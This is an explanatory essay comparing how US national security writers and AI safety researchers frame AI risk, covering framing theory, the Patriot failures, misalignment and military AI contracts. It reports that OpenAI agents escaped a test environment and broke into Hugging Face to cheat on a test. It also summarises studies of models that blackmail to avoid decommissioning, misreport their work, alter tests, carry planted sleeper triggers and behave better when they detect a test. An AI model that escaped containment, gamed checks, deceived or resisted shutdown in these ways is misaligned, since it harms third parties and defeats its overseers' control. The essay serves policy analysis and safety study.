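# How the national security community and AI safety researchers frame AI risk

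## Who the two communities are and what framing means

In the United States, the national security community and AI safety researchers both write at length about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but they tend to describe those dangers in different terms. The national security community includes defense and intelligence officials, military officers and educators, defense companies, and the think tanks and journals that serve them. AI safety researchers work in laboratories, universities and institutes, studying how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives that people intend. Officials who decide what to buy, test or forbid hear from both groups.

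A break-in in July 2026 gave both groups the same event to describe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off some safeguards and put the models in an isolated environment with limited internet access, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

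Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, considered the Hugging Face breach the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm spread across the early internet in 1988. In Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), he predicted that it would change how people think about infrastructure. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud products for federal use, told an audience that included MeriTalk that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed should not sell to the government. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) collected warnings from former officials that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

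An alignment researcher starts from the behavior of the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had given the agents a test, and they worked together to break into another company, apparently to cheat on the test. The behavior that led to the break-in had formed two months earlier, in May, according to an OpenAI technical report covered by the news site CyberScoop (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI*). In this account, something had gone wrong before the break-in, and the agents were pursuing an aim that nobody had given them.

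Both accounts are accurate, but they put different things first. Otto reported that OpenAI itself blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security.

### Framing and referent objects

Communication scholars call that choice framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text may not include all four. In Entman's example, American journalists who used the cold war frame presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

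The best-known evidence that framing matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first program would "save" 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When told instead that 400 people "will die" under the same program, 22 percent chose it.

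Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone in the news proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers.

Security scholars also use the term "referent object". *The Basics of Securitisation Theory*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on how issues come to count as security threats, defines it as the thing under threat. A speaker may say that AI endangers a mission, a state or humanity, and much depends on which one they name. Adding the referent object to Entman's four functions gives five questions to ask about any statement on AI risk. For the July break-in, the answers are roughly as follows.

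| Question | Security officials | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | An intrusion at machine speed | Agents pursuing an aim nobody gave them |
| What caused it? | An autonomous attacker and weak defenses | The way the developer trained and tested the agents |
| Who is at fault? | Suppliers too slow to respond | The developer |
| What is the remedy? | Faster defense and stricter purchasing | Changes to the agents' behavior, and closer watch over them |
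| What is under threat? | Infrastructure and government networks | People's control over AI systems |

The two remedies are compatible, but neither can replace the other. Faster patching would not make the agents less inclined to cheat, and an old government network would still be open to human attackers even if the agents behaved better.

### Where each community writes

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) sets out its aims in strategy documents and gives instructions in directives, and it uses both to tell commanders and program managers what to build, test or buy. Officers and faculty write for other officers in war-college and service journals, such as the Army War College's *Parameters*. Commentary sites publish faster. War on the Rocks advertises itself as "National security. For insiders. By insiders," and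 its essays often address the government directly. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) is typical in that it praises a presidential memorandum of June 2026 and then makes a request. Think tanks propose longer programs. Scholars at the Hoover Institution, for instance, want the United States to use the most capable AI to evaluate and counter what its most dangerous enemies could do with the same technology.

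Defense companies write to sell their products. Scale AI said that it had trained Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's Llama model, on doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies designed to "align" with Pentagon guidelines for armed conflict. In this context, "align" means to comply with a customer's rules.

Safety researchers publish technical papers, and those at AI companies also write reports on their companies' models. Some write books for the general public. Researchers also debate drafts and half-formed ideas on public forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which have no real counterpart in a military hierarchy.

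These differences in genre make the two communities' framings harder to compare. If a directive on weapons testing omits human extinction, we can infer little about whether its authors believe in that risk, because such a directive wouldn't discuss it anyway. The two readerships also overlap more than they seem to. Defense One, a news site for the defense world, ran an account of the July break-in that a safety researcher could have written. *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) described hundreds of agents that collaborated, disguised their actions and even sacrificed themselves.

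### Alignment and loss of control

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the objectives people intended for it, and misaligned if it does not. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The July break-in was a case of misalignment, but only partly a loss of control, because people did regain control.

Misalignment is possible because developers set an objective for a modern AI system, and the system develops its own strategies for meeting it during training. Developers do not write out its behavior line by line. HSToday, a homeland-security outlet, lists three ways this can go wrong: the developer may specify the objective badly, the system may learn it incorrectly, or the system may carry it out in unexpected ways.

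The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any final goal. But intermediate steps such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for many different final goals. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore have reason to resist people who tried to turn it off, even without malice. Because Bostrom was reasoning about machines that did not exist, skeptics found his argument easy to set aside.

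Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed the subject in terms of ordinary machine learning. It focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might shut off its own camera, an example of what researchers call reward hacking. The paper also covered tasks too large for people to check in full, robots that experiment dangerously while learning, and systems that face conditions unlike those in their training. The agents of July 2026, which pursued the score, resemble the robot that shuts off its camera more than Bostrom's paperclip maker.

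Defense writers have since adopted the term "alignment." The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines it almost as above, as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives (CNAS, 2026). In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts "imperfect alignment" in order to move fast.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to this and complains of "safety revisionism". It argues that technologists are substituting ill-defined notions such as alignment for the strict safety frameworks that have governed nuclear systems since the Cold War. The complaint has some force, since one word can cover both Bostrom's worry and Scale AI's sales pitch. But a framework that checks a system against its specification has trouble with agents that behave well until they find a way around the test, which is the case alignment researchers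 care about most.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people deliberately use a system to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out a third source, which they called structure, meaning the incentives and conditions under which people build and use the technology. Their example is the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and were not misused. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped bring on a war that few had planned.

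The division matters because each part suggests a different way to intervene. Someone worried about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone worried about accidents wants engineers to be more careful. In the structural view, changing any one person's behavior may leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope can matter more than what triggered the slide.

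Their main AI example is the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in 2018. Investigators showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. OpenAI's researchers also switched off safeguards before the July break-in. The cases are only loosely parallel, because the researchers did so to measure what the models could do, but both raise the question of what the surrounding rules require of a company. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued in Fortune (2026) that no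 existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell the public, or even the government, about the breach.

Security writers have mostly stressed misuse, while alignment researchers have mostly stressed accidents. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that the large AI companies have concentrated on alignment, safety and broad access, while public discussion of national security has focused on cyber operations, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons. HSToday similarly criticizes its own field for paying less attention to problems of control than to hostile actors, and says that control problems might be at least as dangerous.

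Both communities discuss structural risks, but under different names. Defense writers usually mean rivalry between states. They ask, for example, whether AI could tempt a country to strike first by helping it find a rival's nuclear missile submarines. Safety researchers more often mean competition between laboratories that cut corners to release a model first.

The word "accident" has also become awkward because it covers both a self-driving car that misreads the road and an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems to cheat on a test. Engineers would fix these problems in quite different ways.

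### What the communities share

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, is the clearest attempt to put safety research into terms that defense professionals use. It ranks crises by how far they stretch a state's ability to respond. Emergencies and disasters call for local and regional responses. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilization or in human extinction. The report sorts the sources of catastrophe into four groups: new capabilities, technical failures, the insertion of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies develop AI. It lists alignment and loss of control as two of the technical failures.

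Drexel and Withers take much of their content from safety research but not their framing, and their scale measures catastrophes by their effect on the state. They consider catastrophes originating in China an underrated danger, and they warn against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology they see as strategically indispensable. In 2024 they also judged that existing AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any domain, an assessment that quickly became outdated.

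The communities also share funders. Georgetown founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has been one of the largest funders of alignment research. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, supported the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Shared funding doesn't determine what either community concludes, but it makes agreement between a security think tank and a safety institute weaker evidence than it would be if they had no funders in common.

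People also move between the two communities. When he wrote about structure, Zwetsloot held posts at Georgetown and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for its support. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and now heads RAND. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has explained military AI to a safety audience in a podcast interview with Rodriguez, and Toner has done the same with Wiblin. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* features former government officials who now do national security work at the two companies. One of them described the risk side of the job as AI helping "a bad actor", a description a Pentagon official might also use.

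Safety researchers disagree about whether involving the military is good. Those in favor point to its money, its skill at keeping secrets, and the legitimacy it could lend to fears about AI that many people still find strange. Others reply that a clumsy briefing could turn officials against AI safety for years, or that a large government program would waste the money.

A harsher objection appeared on a safety forum in November 2024, as leading AI developers began to offer tailored services to the Pentagon. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024) notes that developers first train a model with both wanted and unwanted abilities and only then adjust its behavior. Because the adjustment methods reinforce whatever responses the trainer prefers, the post argues, the military could use them to build "anti-aligned" models that specialize in cyberweapons or propaganda. It could do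 so in secret while drawing on public research, and most new alignment work would then be dual-use. The post concedes that outsiders could never test whether the military's own standards would prevent this, which also means that they could not show it was happening. The complaint is about the operators rather than alignment itself, since a cyberweapon that does exactly what its operators intend is aligned in the usual sense of the word.

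People inside the companies can hold milder views and still be uneasy about work on weapons and surveillance. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity would prefer that AI companies work on science, health care and education before weapons or spying, and that another company do the weapons and spying work if someone must. The employee also ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI and thinks it gets too little attention.

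The national security community is no more united. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in the community and found no consensus on what a world with powerful AI would require. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought AI's effect on the military would depend less on the technology than on whether the services could absorb it. Others feared faster decisions in a crisis, or authoritarian surveillance. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described decision-makers caught between people who say AI "will end the human race" and others who say it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

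## Unreliable systems and misaligned systems

An unreliable system has the right objective but falls short of it, while a misaligned system pursues the wrong objective, possibly very well. An air defense battery that fires at an incoming missile and misses is unreliable. A battery that has learned to fire at anything fast and low, because every target it saw in training was fast and low, is misaligned even if it never misses.

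"Alignment" is sometimes a new word for the old problem of unreliability. It is easy to assume that it always is, because the Pentagon has decades of experience with unreliable machines, and most of its testing policy grew out of that experience. But improving a misaligned system can make it more dangerous. Better sensors help an unreliable weapons battery that misses its targets, but they increase the danger from a misaligned one that picks the wrong targets.

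### The Patriot failures

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery meant to stop such missiles never engaged it. GAO, Congress's auditor, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Patriot's computer predicted where a missile would appear next from its speed and the time of the last radar contact, and searched only there. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. Converting that count into a real number with 24 bits of precision lost a little accuracy, and the loss grew with the count.

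After one hour of running, the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the patch of sky by 7 meters. After 20 hours the shift was 137 meters, enough to leave a Scud outside the patch. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its patch had shifted by 687 meters.

The Army had learned of the flaw from Israeli data two weeks earlier, and engineers released a fix on February 16. On February 21, the Army warned users of "very long run times" without saying how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for days on end. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

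During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots failed in the opposite way, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 and killing three allied service members. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, reconstructs both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In his account, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew trusted the classification. Commanders then put their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Later, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead.

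Hawley calls the Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to confuse with a target. Army training made the problem worse by teaching crews to trust the machine without question. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define this habit, automation bias, as over-relying on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. Hawley had warned of it in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and included similar incidents in its training. Hawley still found the training too short, and crews kept making the same kinds of error in operational tests.

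These were failures of reliability in the sense that nobody disputed what the Patriot was for. But the military's own scholars have noticed that a machine can meet its requirements and still do the wrong thing. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out that investigators usually say software has failed only when the code does not meet its performance requirements. By that standard, the Navy could find nothing wrong with the navigation software on the USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. The article puts much of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software, settling the requirements first and hearing from users last, when changes are expensive. At Dhahran, the specialists who knew about the clock had discounted the possibility that soldiers would leave the computer on.

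Alignment researchers also worry that a trained system can learn something other than what its engineers intended, even when they write the right requirement. In ordinary software, the right requirement produces the right behavior as long as engineers implement it correctly.

### From accidents to "justified confidence"

The military uses testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to decide whether to trust a system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes verification as checking that a system meets its safety specifications as designed, and validation as confirming that it serves its purpose in the field without unacceptable risk. Both require someone to have stated what the system should do, but computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School noted in a report for the Navy that the specifications of AI systems are often only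 implicit.

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, moved the discussion from single weapons to the whole military in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expected AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems to bring accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and he predicted that the national security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates." He argued that superior weapons discourage attacks but not accidents. Rivals also copy new technology quickly, so each advance adds more complex systems that can interact badly, many of them run by people with lower safety standards. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). He wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, to design systems so that it can recover when they fail, and to work with its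 opponents on shared reporting and contingency plans.

Danzig's "loss of control" can happen when technology is too complicated for its owners to understand, even if the machine has no aim of its own. According to a summary of a Foreign Affairs article that CNAS (2019) published a year later, the danger was that countries would rush out unsafe systems, and there was "no need to fear a robot uprising." Even so, Open Philanthropy, a funder of alignment research, paid for Danzig's report and then recommended another $400,352 to spread the report's ideas, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

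In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which concern failure. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a "reliable" capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life. A "governable" capability lets people detect unintended consequences and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Governability would apply to a misaligned system too, since an operator can switch the system off without knowing why it misbehaved. The reliability principle fits a radar better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the uses of a system that people can ask to do almost anything.

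The National Security Commission on AI went further in its final report of 2021. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of one chapter, says the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of traditional systems is insufficient for AI. It calls for "an entirely new type" of TEVV, with continuous testing and with standards and metrics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The commissioners wanted officials to ask how much confidence in a machine is enough in a given circumstance. But they still described failures mainly as rates of false positives and false negatives, which count mistakes without showing whether they all lean in one direction.

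The idea of a wrong objective reached the defense world that same year. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown's CSET, sorts failures into three groups: failures of robustness, in which unusual inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer meant; and failures of assurance, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control it. The brief credits this scheme to the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats robustness and alignment as separate research problems.

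Arnold and Toner illustrated their categories with hypothetical accidents. In one, a missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors, and China retaliates. In another, insurgents paint patterns on school buses that make an Air Force targeting system label them as enemy vehicles. Both are failures of robustness. The specification failures are all civilian: a power company wears out its turbines in pursuit of profit, and a chip factory destroys its own machines because its software was set to minimize outages on the packaging line. In 2021, it was apparently still harder to imagine a weapon with the wrong goal than one that makes mistakes.

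### How a system learns the wrong objective

Two routes to misalignment come up again and again, and researchers have demonstrated both in simple experiments.

The first is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers wanted a robotic arm to grasp an object. They had no formula for a good grasp, so they asked people to judge the attempts through a camera, and the training process strengthened whatever the people approved of. At some point the arm placed itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the people approved. Because they could judge only what the camera showed, the arm was trained to look as if it was grasping the object.

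The same thing happens with far more capable systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. *Reward Hacking* (2025), by the US policy group ARI, reports that the model instead rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast.

The other route is goal misgeneralization, where the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent on video game levels and rewarded it only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so an agent that had learned to go right would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge.

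These failures need different remedies. To address reward hacking, the developer has to measure success better, for example with a second camera. The coin agent's reward was already right, so it instead needed training levels with the coin in other places.

### A targeting model that learned a proxy

Goal misgeneralization can turn better technology into worse results. Suppose the Army trains a model on drone footage to find mobile missile launchers. The footage comes from a few exercises in which every launcher sat under camouflage netting and no other vehicle did. "Find launchers" and "find vehicles under netting" therefore give the same answer for every training image, and for every test image too, because the Army took those from the same exercises. The model learns to find netting, which is easier to see, and gets a nearly perfect test score.

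The Army then sends the model to a region where farmers hang netting over their trucks to keep off the sun. Suppose 20 launchers and 80 trucks are under netting there. A version of the model that detects half of the netted vehicles flags 10 launchers and 40 trucks. An improved version that detects 95 percent flags 19 launchers and 76 trucks, so it finds 9 more launchers but also puts 36 more farmers in danger.

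In general, let *p* be the share of netted vehicles that are real targets, and *d* the share of netted vehicles that the model detects. The number of correct targets is proportional to *d* × *p*, and the number of wrong ones to *d* × (1 − *p*). Raising *d* increases both and leaves their ratio unchanged. If *p* is below one half, every improvement in detection adds more wrong targets than correct ones. By contrast, a model that had learned what launchers look like but received poor images would, with a better sensor, find more launchers and mistake fewer trucks for them.

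A defense engineer could object that this is just brittleness, and that testers have always known to worry about conditions unlike those in training. I think the objection is mostly right for a model that only labels pictures. Arnold and Toner themselves classify a similar case as a robustness problem: a hypothetical skin cancer app that fails on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. The distinction between unreliable and misaligned matters more once a system can plan and act. An agent that also assigned the drones would keep sending them where the netting was, and its mistakes would compound.

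### The case made in *Off Target*

*Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, is the fullest attempt to explain this difference to a defense audience. They begin with the Patriot and argue that misalignment adds three difficulties to ordinary unreliability. First, greater capability can make the outcome worse, as with the netting. Second, the fault can go unnoticed during development because the wrong objective produces the right behavior in tests. Third, errors are more likely to compound. A merely imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel, while a misaligned one keeps optimizing for the wrong thing and may counteract attempts to correct it.

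They also suspect that misalignment is more likely to surface in war. Combat is full of situations missing from the training data, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work can require secrecy, deception and force, but only when authorized. A more speculative worry is that models have been trained on many stories about military AI turning on its operators and may imitate that behavior. These concerns are plausible, but the evidence is thin, and the paper acknowledges that little research has examined whether military settings change how often models misbehave.

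Its evidence on frontier models is stronger, though it dates almost entirely from 2025:

- Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. When a model learned that it faced decommissioning and that an executive was having an affair, it regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers conceded that so many cues would rarely coincide in real use.
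- OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use. The model sometimes made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even when its instructions forbade this.
- Anthropic researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a particular trigger appeared. These passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. Since the researchers had planted it, the experiment shows that tests can miss such behavior, and it says little about how often it arises by itself.

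CNAS attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since late 2024, but it also strengthens any behavior that scores well, including cheating. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to this cheating, known as reward hacking, but both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less.

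The paper described models copying themselves to outside systems as not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because they lacked the hacking skills to escape a reasonably secure environment. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, that reason is no longer very reassuring. The break-in was also a case of reward hacking outside the laboratory, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier experiments as contrived.

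### Whether more testing would be enough

A military tester would naturally respond by testing more, which is usually the right approach for unreliable systems. An endurance test would have exposed the Patriot's clock error, and the Army ran one after Dhahran.

Showing high reliability through testing alone takes many trials, though. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The strictest grade on a safety scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. Arnold and Toner similarly point out that checking a sample of a system's decisions can show that it behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

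That calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The targeting model could have passed 30,000 trials, or 3 million, on footage from the same exercises, but a single test picture of a farm truck under a net would have exposed its wrong objective. More testing helps detect a wrong objective only if someone thinks of a situation in which it leads to different behavior than the right one.

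Another assumption is that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. For a missile battery, this was too obvious to need stating. In some of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, according to CNAS. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so less than 10 percent of the time. To see whether this awareness affected behavior, Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with it. The model then misbehaved more, which means that at least some of its good conduct had depended on recognizing the test.

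Those figures describe models from 2025, but the concern remains. In May 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that evaluation awareness can undermine security assessments. It asked for "white-box" access, meaning the ability to look inside a model as well as at its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can sometimes read an intention to cheat there. CNAS warns government buyers that rejecting any model with such reasoning gives developers a motive to train the reasoning away, which may remove the evidence without stopping the cheating.

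### The objection from safety engineering

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, think the military should distrust this whole line of work. They made the charge of "safety revisionism," which draws on the history of how engineers came to decide what is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. He held that society decides how much risk it will bear and that technologists should only measure it. For nuclear plants he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number that is open to dispute but that a regulator can check a plant against.

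Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped its thresholds. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. AI companies have applied the term to claims that, for example, a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging an attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, it now means probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and West also object to testing general capabilities, since aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a vehicle for all purposes. In their view, alignment concerns a system's intent, while safety engineering concerns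 the harm a system may do to its surroundings.

Later events have weakened part of this criticism. Khlaaf and West treated worries about autonomous models as speculative and hard to verify, and wrote that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The July agents found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Khlaaf and West's definition of safety also leaves room for alignment, since it covers harm that arises "due to the system intent itself." An engineer listing the hazards of an AI agent now has to include the possibility that it attacks another company to improve its score, and alignment researchers study when that happens.

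Some AI safety researchers have also drawn on the older discipline. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, built their framework on theories of industrial accidents and of organizations that run hazardous technology well. Apollo Research came closer to a practical answer in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), although it was not replying to Khlaaf and West. The memo describes scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding them, as a failure to meet the Pentagon's existing principles of reliability and governability. It proposes that the military test for scheming in its ordinary test pipeline, first in controlled environments and then in realistic ones with low stakes and unclassified data. Agencies would record the results they expect before testing, and contracts for prototypes would state acceptable failure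 rates.

However, Apollo does not say what those rates should be, and CNAS does not propose a pass mark either. Khlaaf and West are right that an official can learn little from a test for deception until somebody has decided how much deception is too much, and that a company selling the model should not make that decision.

### What testing policy followed

Concern about unreliability has produced a large body of rules. The military has a standard, MIL-STD-882, for eliminating hazards where possible and minimizing the rest, and its acquisition programs go through developmental and then operational testing. The military has also added restrictions after specific accidents. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in force.

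Policy on misalignment is newer and mostly directs agencies to develop frameworks and standards. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to refine their frameworks for AI assurance. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before acquiring them, including commercial models for classified networks. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy accepted "imperfect alignment" without defining it, but a presidential memorandum that June defined steerability and controllability separately.

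CNAS wants agencies to use these provisions to treat alignment and reliability as separate problems. It recommends realistic test environments modeled on the ranges where the military practices cyber operations, public funding for alignment research that companies have little commercial reason to do, and cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. It also recommends that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

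The recommendation that departs furthest from traditional TEVV is to run "control evaluations", which assume that the model is misaligned. A red team gets the same access the model would have, such as email accounts or code repositories, and tries to do harm without triggering the safeguards. If the team succeeds, the agency learns that its safeguards would not stop a hostile model, whether or not the model it bought is hostile.

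## Whose objectives a military AI should follow

Someone must decide which objectives a system should have before anyone can call it misaligned. A military AI's objectives could come from an officer, the company that trained the model, or the law, so people who all want an "aligned" military AI may want quite different systems.

Some people want a military AI to obey the chain of command. Others want it to stay within the limits its developer set through training or in a contract. Still others want it to follow law and ethics, whether the order comes from a lieutenant, the president or the developer's chief executive.

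These wishes usually coincide. A model that plans fuel deliveries for an armored division satisfies everyone if the fuel arrives. The wishes conflict when an officer orders something lawful that the developer has prohibited, or something unlawful that the developer never thought to prohibit. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced each other in court in a dispute over lawful uses.

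### The quarrel over two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed history. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

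Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitor inside Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address." In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

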